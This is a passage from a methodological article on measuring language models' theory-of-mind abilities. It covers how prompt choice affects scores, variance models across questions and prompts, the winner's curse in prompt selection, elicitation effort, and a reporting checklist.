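| Training on answers with model-written rules to copy | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with free reasoning | 67.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a rule | 74.2% |

The prompt includes an instruction to find a rule but not the rule itself, so it gives away less than a solved example would. The 7-point gain is therefore some evidence that the models had relevant knowledge they weren't applying. But part of the gain probably came from more answers being in the required machine-readable format. With the plain prompt, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 28.9% on BigToM, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Asking for a rule more than doubled that score, which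 suggests that many of the earlier answers were unreadable rather than wrong.

Training the models to copy good rules lowered their scores, so stating a rule is not the same as using it. After reinforcement learning, Oh and colleagues gave the models' rules to GPT-4o-mini as extra context. Rules from the larger models mostly helped it, but rules from the two smallest made it less accurate. One of those two, the 1.5-billion-parameter model, had tripled its own HiToM score, so its rules didn't express what it had learned. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they rewarded the format and the answer, but not whether the rule was true. They also trained and tested on the same four test sets, two of which have the shortcuts that Zhong and colleagues found.

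Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, looked for unused knowledge inside the models. Their opening example is a negotiation over camping supplies. When asked directly what the other person wants, the model correctly answers firewood. When told only to continue the negotiation, it offers water. It makes a sensible offer only when the prompt tells it to consider the other person's mental state.

To find where a model holds such information, the researchers ran two copies of it. They gave one copy the dialogue and passed its activations (the numbers each layer computes) at a chosen layer to the other copy, which then had to answer questions about the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions. Early layers worked best. The second copy was right about one speaker's desires 40.8% of the time with activations from Llama 3's layer 2, compared with 2.4% with those from layer 24.

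The experiment doesn't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that models have an intrinsic capacity for theory of mind, located mainly in the early layers. Early activations are still close to the text, so the second copy may be recovering the dialogue from them and making the inference itself. If so, it should score about the same as the ordinary model, which scored 39.8%.

Li and colleagues then adjusted the early layers so that the second copy gave the correct answers, and used the adjusted model to negotiate. Human judges rated its use of theory of mind at 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.165 for the original Llama 3. Prompting the original model to infer the other person's state before replying raised its score to 0.275. The adjusted model used what it inferred without being told to. However, the adjustment involved training on correct labels, so the improvement could equally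 have come from new learning or from an ability the model already had.

The same gap appears when models have to respond to a partner. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to them. Many open models predicted well but struggled to adapt, even to partners who behaved very simply. A prompt that raises scores on prediction questions may therefore not change how a model behaves towards others.

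### Judging a particular gain

Three checks help distinguish a prompt that reveals an ability from one that does part of the task: whether the prompt contains information about the answer, whether the gain transfers to new types of item, and whether the model elsewhere takes the step supplied by the prompt without being told to.

An evaluator can work out what a model would score by following the prompt's hint mechanically. If a first-order story has been correctly filtered, the model can get a perfect score by naming the only location left. If the prompt asks "What does Sally know?", the mechanical strategy is to always answer that she doesn't know, which fails on true-belief controls. Only the part of a gain beyond what such a strategy would score can count as evidence of ability.

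Transfer to new items is informative only if the shortcut that solves the old items doesn't also solve the new ones. Moving from third-order to fourth-order questions on HiToM doesn't meet this condition, because one rule solves both. Altered stories are a better choice, and the chain-of-thought gains that Nickel and colleagues measured almost disappeared on them.

The last check bears directly on the disputed step of noticing. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, Claude kept the characters' beliefs separate in its reasoning without being told to. For a model like that, "What does Sally know?" adds nothing it wouldn't produce itself, so a gain from adding the question would favour the hidden-ability reading. If a model never raises the question of what someone knows in ordinary conversation or in a game, the prompt supplies that step.

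GPT-4's gain from SimToM partly reflects an ability it already had and partly a step that the prompt supplied. GPT-4 did the filtering itself and stayed accurate on the first-order controls, so it could evidently work out what a character had seen and answer accordingly. But on first-order false-belief questions, it almost never did so until the prompt stated that the character's knowledge mattered. The prompt therefore supplied the recognition that this inference was needed.

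## How to run and report a prompt-sensitive test

An evaluator has to decide what a theory-of-mind test is for before choosing its prompts, because different purposes call for different scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, also starts with the purpose of the evaluation.

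To find out what a model could do, for example in a safety assessment, an evaluator wants the best score it can reach with a prompt that leaves the reasoning to the model. To predict how a chatbot will behave in use, the evaluator wants its score under the prompts its users write. To compare a model with people, the evaluator has to give both the same instructions, examples and scoring.

### One data set, three answers

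The ToMi scores from Wilf and colleagues' SimToM experiment show how much the purpose matters. The table covers the false-belief questions.

| | Plain | Chain of thought | SimToM | Mean | Prompt spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.25% | 34.0% | 81.0% | 60.75% | 47 points |
| GPT-4 | 25.5% | 74.25% | 87.75% | 62.5% | 62.25 points |
| Leader | GPT-3.5-Turbo by 41.75 | GPT-4 by 40.25 | GPT-4 by 6.75 | GPT-4 by 1.75 | |

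If the question is what each model could do, GPT-4 leads by 6.75 points, because SimToM gave both models their best score.

Which model would serve users better depends on how many of them ask it to reason. If a share *q* of users do so and the rest ask a plain question, GPT-3.5-Turbo's expected score is 67.25 − 33.25*q* and GPT-4's is 25.5 + 48.75*q*. GPT-4 would therefore be the better choice only if more than about 51% of users asked it to reason.

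These six scores can't show how the models compare with people, because Wilf and colleagues did not give people the same questions under matching instructions.

Sampling error can't explain the reversals. The standard error of a score *s* on *n* questions is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which is between 1.6 and 2.4 points for these six scores with 400 questions. The prompt spreads are about 20 and 26 times the 2.4-point error. Even GPT-4's 6.75-point lead with SimToM is more than twice the standard error of that lead, which is about 2.6 points.

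Much of the disagreement disappears when the true-belief controls count equally. The next table averages each model's accuracy on the two kinds of question.

| | Plain | Chain of thought | SimToM | Prompt spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 60.75% | 55.75% | 66.0% | 10.25 points |
| GPT-4 | 58.1% | 68.0% | 84.75% | 26.6 points |

Averaging the two scores shrinks GPT-3.5-Turbo's lead under the plain prompt from 41.75 points to 2.6, which could be chance. The large lead came mostly from GPT-4's tendency to name the object's actual location. The average can also mislead, since a model that always named the actual location would score 50%. Evaluators should therefore report both scores and their average.

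### Questions, prompts and chance

The standard errors above reflect only the luck of which questions were in the sample. They leave out the luck of which prompt the evaluator happened to write. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, puts both into one statistical model. In a simplified form, the score for question *i* under prompt *p* on a single run is

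*y* = *μ* + *aᵢ* + *bₚ* + *cᵢₚ* + *e*.

Here *μ* is the average score over all the questions and prompts the evaluator might have used. *aᵢ* is how much easier question *i* is than average, and *bₚ* is how much prompt *p* raises or lowers scores on average. The interaction *cᵢₚ* is how much the prompt's effect on question *i* differs from its average effect, and *e* is the variation between identical runs.

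If *A*, *B*, *C* and *E* are the variances of the last four terms, the mean over *I* questions and *P* prompts, with *R* runs of each combination, has the variance

*A*/*I* + *B*/*P* + *C*/(*IP*) + *E*/(*IPR*).

More questions shrink every term except *B*/*P*, which only more prompts can reduce. More runs shrink only the last term.

Suppose a model scores about 70%, and its score varies across prompt wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. Then *B* is 9 squared percentage points. In the same units, let *A* be 1,200 and let *C* and *E* sum to 900, with one run per combination.

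| Design | Answers needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 questions, one prompt | 400 | 3.8 points |
| 4,000 questions, one prompt | 4,000 | 3.1 points |
| 400 questions, each under ten prompts | 4,000 | 2.0 points |
| 400 questions, divided among ten prompts | 400 | 2.5 points |

The usual formula ignores *B*, so it would give 2.3 points for the first design and 0.7 for the second. With 4,000 questions, the evaluator would report a very narrow interval around the score for one arbitrary prompt. Messing found this effect in a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, where people compare pairs of chatbot answers. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals built from one judge model and one prompt contained the target value only 78% of the time.

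The last design in the table splits the questions evenly among ten prompts and asks each question once. It takes no more model calls than an ordinary run and estimates the average score much more precisely. However, each prompt's score is based on only 40 questions, which is too few to measure how much scores vary between prompts.

NIST, the US standards institute, has applied related statistical models to 22 language models on three benchmarks and reports that the statistical models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

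#### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions under the same prompts, a question or prompt that is easier for both by the same amount doesn't change the difference between their scores, but a prompt that helps one model more than the other does. Kamal and colleagues found clear interactions of this kind, and argue that no single score can describe robustness because it depends on the combination of model, data set and prompt change.

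In the ToMi data, the interaction between model and prompt is very large. GPT-4 scores 41.75 points lower than GPT-3.5-Turbo under the first prompt, but 40.25 and 6.75 points higher under the second and third. If those prompts were a random sample of ways to ask, GPT-4's mean lead of 1.75 points would have a standard error of about 24 points.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) works out how such interactions affect tests that a language model scores. The smallest difference between two systems that a test can reliably detect is about 1.96√(2*σ*²), where *σ*² is the error variance of each system's score. Only adding judges, not questions, reduces the part of *σ*² that comes from a judge favouring one system.

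The same arithmetic applies to prompts. If each model's response to a particular prompt varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, a test with one prompt can't reliably detect a difference smaller than 8.3 points, however many questions it has. With ten prompts, the limit falls to 2.6 points.

#### Which prompts belong in one average

Messing treats prompts as a random sample only if they keep the task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring the same. A plain prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt don't meet this condition, and Messing recommends treating them as separate design factors. By contrast, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats a basic prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt and a retrieval-style prompt as samples from a wider universe of common strategies.

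Messing's rule suits theory-of-mind tests better. SimToM adds a step that the plain prompt leaves out, so an average of the two scores doesn't measure any particular ability. Averaging across strategies makes sense for predicting performance in actual use, but then the weights should match how often people use each strategy. An evaluator can average over several wordings of the same strategy, such as asking a plain question.

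The effect of wording varies too much between tests to assume its size in advance. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. Terms involving prompts made up 2.7% of the variance of the estimated average. A fifth prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

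By contrast, Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, report that prompt templates usually influence a model's output more than the questions do. They studied models with at most 4 billion parameters and measured the raw numbers from which a model computes its next-word probabilities. Those numbers can change a lot without changing the model's top answer, so the two findings are compatible.

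A small pilot can show which case applies. The evaluator runs perhaps 30 questions under several prompts, estimates the variances, and puts the remaining budget where it reduces the error most. The pilot needs at least two runs of each question and prompt combination, because a single run can't separate the interaction *C* from the run-to-run variation *E*.

### Summarizing several prompts

In 2024, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues proposed different ways to summarize a model's scores across prompts, depending on the purpose. The maximum suits a developer who will pick the best prompt, and the average suits a test of general robustness. Their combined score multiplies the maximum by 1 − (maximum − average), which lowers the score of a model that does much better with its best prompt than on average. For the six ToMi scores, this gives 64.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 65.6% for GPT-4. Yet each model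 leads the other by more than 40 points under a different prompt, so a combined score can't replace the separate ones.

*Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian-language benchmark, uses the same three measures. *TREAT* (2025), which tests models on programming tasks, reports the average over several prompts. Most models kept their rank on TREAT when the prompt changed, so the large reversals on ToMi are not typical of every kind of test.

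Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone could move accuracy by up to 76 points, and argued for publishing the range of scores across plausible formats. Hua and colleagues' work on rigid scoring suggests that part of such a range can come from misread answers, but publishing it still guards against selective reporting. In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tested ten models that handle images and text under 61 types of prompt and found deviations of up to 15%. They note that published results often show a model's best case under carefully selected prompts.

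Running every question under every prompt is expensive, and a method called PromptEval avoids it. The evaluator runs only a fraction of the combinations and fits a Rasch model, which psychologists use for exams. In its basic form, each prompt has a strength *θₚ*, each question has a difficulty *βᵢ*, and the chance of a correct answer is

1/(1 + e^−(*θₚ* − *βᵢ*)).

The fitted values then fill in the missing combinations.

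This form assumes that a stronger prompt helps on every question. That assumption fails badly on ToMi, where chain of thought raised GPT-4's false-belief score by about 49 points and lowered its true-belief score by 29. An evaluator who uses PromptEval on a theory-of-mind test should at least fit false-belief and true-belief questions separately.

A modest number of prompts is often enough. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same spread and ranking stability as more than 100 on school science questions. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judge models instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as the single-prompt, single-judge design and cut the error by only another 5%. Much of the overall reduction came from the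 extra judges, which a multiple-choice theory-of-mind test doesn't need.

### Choosing a prompt without inflating its score

An evaluator who tries ten prompts and reports the highest score will usually report too high a number, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. Each measured score is the prompt's true score plus some luck, and choosing the highest favours prompts that were lucky.

If *k* prompts are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected inflation is

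E[max(*Z*₁, …, *Zₖ*)] × *σ*,

where the *Z*s are standard normal variables and *σ* is the standard error of one score. The first factor is 0.85 for three prompts and 1.54 for ten. With 400 questions and a true score of 70%, *σ* is about 2.3 points, so the best of ten prompts would score about 3.5 points too high.

When all prompts use the same questions, their errors are not independent, because an easy sample raises all the scores together. Only the part of the error that differs between prompts affects which prompt is chosen. With the variances in the earlier example, that part has a standard error of √(900/400) = 1.5 points, and the inflation falls to about 2.3 points.

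The inflation also shrinks when one prompt is clearly better than the rest. SimToM beat the other two prompts by at least 13.5 points for both models, so chance had almost no effect on its selection. The inflation matters most when an evaluator tries many similarly effective prompts on few questions.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this noise explanation in a system that repeatedly rewrites its own prompt and keeps the best of several versions. The experiment chose the winner using between 8 and 256 questions and measured the real gain on 600 held-out questions. The inflation was about as large as the noise model predicts. According to *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), the top-ranked prompt also often changes when the evaluation conditions change, especially if the evaluation budget is small.

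Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect with 11 open models and two automatic prompt-search methods. On mathematics and law questions, the winning prompt's score on the questions used to select it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than a reference score.

That gap overstates the selection bias. The reference is a weighted average over the shortlisted prompts, but a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to a plain average. The best prompt on a list would beat that average even without luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the reporting rules may contribute to the gap.

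Another of their methods gives a fairer comparison by picking the winner on one part of the questions, scoring it on the rest, and averaging the results over ten random splits. When the winner was scored on the same questions used to pick it, its score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. So selection bias was probably below one point in these experiments, which is enough to reverse a close ranking but far smaller than the prompt spreads on ToMi.

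#### Separate questions for selection and testing

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this keeps the evaluator's choice of prompt from biasing the reported score. The usual reason in machine learning, to keep the model from learning the test questions, doesn't apply because the model's weights stay fixed.

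The International Network recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap. The evaluator looks closely at 2 to 5 questions to see how the model behaves, tries out prompts on 70–80% of the questions, and uses the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. According to its guide, these percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of the sets matters more.

The suggested final set would be too small for many theory-of-mind tests. A quarter of ToMi's 400 false-belief questions is 100, so a score of 80% would have a standard error of 4 points. An evaluator choosing among three very different prompts could instead use a quarter of the questions to choose the prompt and the rest for the final test, since a small set is enough to identify a prompt that leads by 13 points. Another option is to average over repeated random splits, as Zhang and colleagues did, which also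 uses all the questions.

The split should also keep related questions in the same set, because many questions in BigToM and FANToM share a story template or a conversation. If questions about one story are in both sets, a prompt that happens to suit that story will score well on both. With script-generated tests such as ToMi, even a split by story leaves the same plot in both sets, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a prompt works beyond those plots needs a second test set or altered stories.

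*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that correcting for the winner's curse reduced the inflation of leaderboard scores, but nearly tied models remained hard to rank.

### How much effort to put into elicitation

A model's best score depends on how hard the evaluator looks for a good prompt. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot, avoid leaks between data sets and report negative results. It tells them to try every prompting technique that could help, including chain of thought. The institute is concerned with dangerous abilities, where underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it. The protocol cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

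METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also advises evaluators to allow for abilities that their prompts failed to bring out. According to PulseAugur's *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks*, METR's procedure starts with basic elicitation. The evaluator then examines the remaining failures and makes a targeted effort to find out what the model could achieve. METR warns that this can overestimate the model's abilities if the evaluator wrongly dismisses some failures as spurious.

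In a theory-of-mind test, a failure is clearly spurious if the reply hit the output cap or gave the correct answer in the wrong format. But the test is meant to detect when a model names the object's actual location instead of where the character believes it is, and a prompt that removes this mistake may be supplying a reasoning step the model missed.

The International Network takes a broader view of elicitation in its guide, saying that it need not aim for the upper limit of a model's abilities. An evaluator who wants to know how a model performs in ordinary use still has to check that the setup isn't stopping the model from working properly. The Network also warns that elicitation can overfit, and recommends recording every change to the prompt, the reason for it and its effect.

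In the system card published with GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledges that its method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals" (quoted by Messing). The method resamples the model's attempts at each problem but keeps the problems fixed. Messing advises readers to treat such intervals as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

#### Equal effort

A comparison of best scores is fair only if each model got a similar chance to reach its best. Wilf and colleagues list ToMi results for nine prompting methods with GPT-3.5-Turbo but only four with GPT-4, so comparing each model's maximum would give GPT-3.5-Turbo more than twice as many attempts. The ranking is unaffected here because both models did best with SimToM plus three solved filtering examples, where GPT-4 led by 91.5% to 85.5%.

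Effort can mean the number of prompts tried, the tokens used or the hours a person spent writing prompts, and these measures can rank the same methods differently. SimToM counts as one method but needs two calls to the model for each question. A reasoning model set to high effort may use far more tokens on a plain question than an ordinary model uses with SimToM.

Using the same prompts for every model is simple, but it favours whichever model the prompts were written for. Giving each model the same prompt-search budget avoids this and lets the prompts differ. The International Network accepts different prompts when the goal is to find out what a model can do, as long as all models are scored the same way.

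#### When to stop

One objection to reporting a best score is that someone can always try another prompt, so the score depends on how long the evaluator searched as well as on the model. Without limits on what the prompt may contain, the search could also end at a prompt that includes the answer.

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to report the score as a function of a stated budget. They define it as the expected score on new questions after a given search method has spent a given number of tokens. On the mathematics questions, the smallest budget of 500,000 tokens raised Qwen2.5-7B's reference score from 30.6% to 33.9%, and 13 times that budget raised it only to 34.3%. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 24.9% to 28.3% with the smallest budget and had reached 30.2% with the largest. A reader can see that further search was unlikely to help the first model much but might still help the second. (These figures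 use the near-average reference, so they describe the shortlisted prompts as a group.)

A flat curve shows only that one search method has stopped finding improvements, so a better prompt may still exist. A method that only rewords the question, for example, might never find SimToM. As a more practical limit, the AI Security Institute suggests matching the effort to the skills and resources of the people whose use of the model is at issue. That might mean a few minutes of rewording by an ordinary user for a chatbot, or weeks of work by experts for an assessment of deliberate misuse.

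The objection also carries less weight against a high score than against a low one. A high score with a fair prompt is evidence of an ability no matter how long the search took, provided the score comes from new questions, whereas a low best score shows only that the prompts tried so far did not work.

### A checklist

*PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) describes a general protocol for preregistering and reporting an AI evaluation. The list below covers requirements specific to theory-of-mind tests.

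Before the run:

- State the purpose, the score it calls for and the main comparison.
- Write several wordings of each kind of prompt, and note what information each kind gives the model about the task.
- Include as many true-belief controls as false-belief questions, and add altered stories with answers that people agree on.
- Set aside questions for the final score, and keep all questions about one story in the same set.
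- Give every model the same prompts or the same search budget.
- If people take the test too, give them the same instructions and examples as the models.
- Choose one scoring rule for all models, including a rule for hedged replies and refusals, and check it by hand on a sample from each prompt.

During the run:

- Record the exact model version, the provider, the date, the temperature and the reasoning effort.
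- Set the thinking limit and the output cap separately, and count the replies that reach each one. If many replies hit the output cap, raise it and run the test again.
- Repeat some questions under an identical prompt to measure the variation between runs.
- Read a sample of wrong answers from each prompt to separate reasoning errors from formatting errors.

In the report:

- Print every prompt in full, including those that lowered the score.
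- Give the false-belief and true-belief scores separately for each prompt and model, with the number of questions and of distinct stories.
- Give the prompt spread, and say whether the confidence intervals allow for the choice of prompt.
- Next to any best score, state how many prompts were in the running, how many tokens the search used, and whether the score comes from questions that played no part in the choice.
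- Publish the answers to individual questions, so that others can apply a different scoring rule or compare two models question by question.
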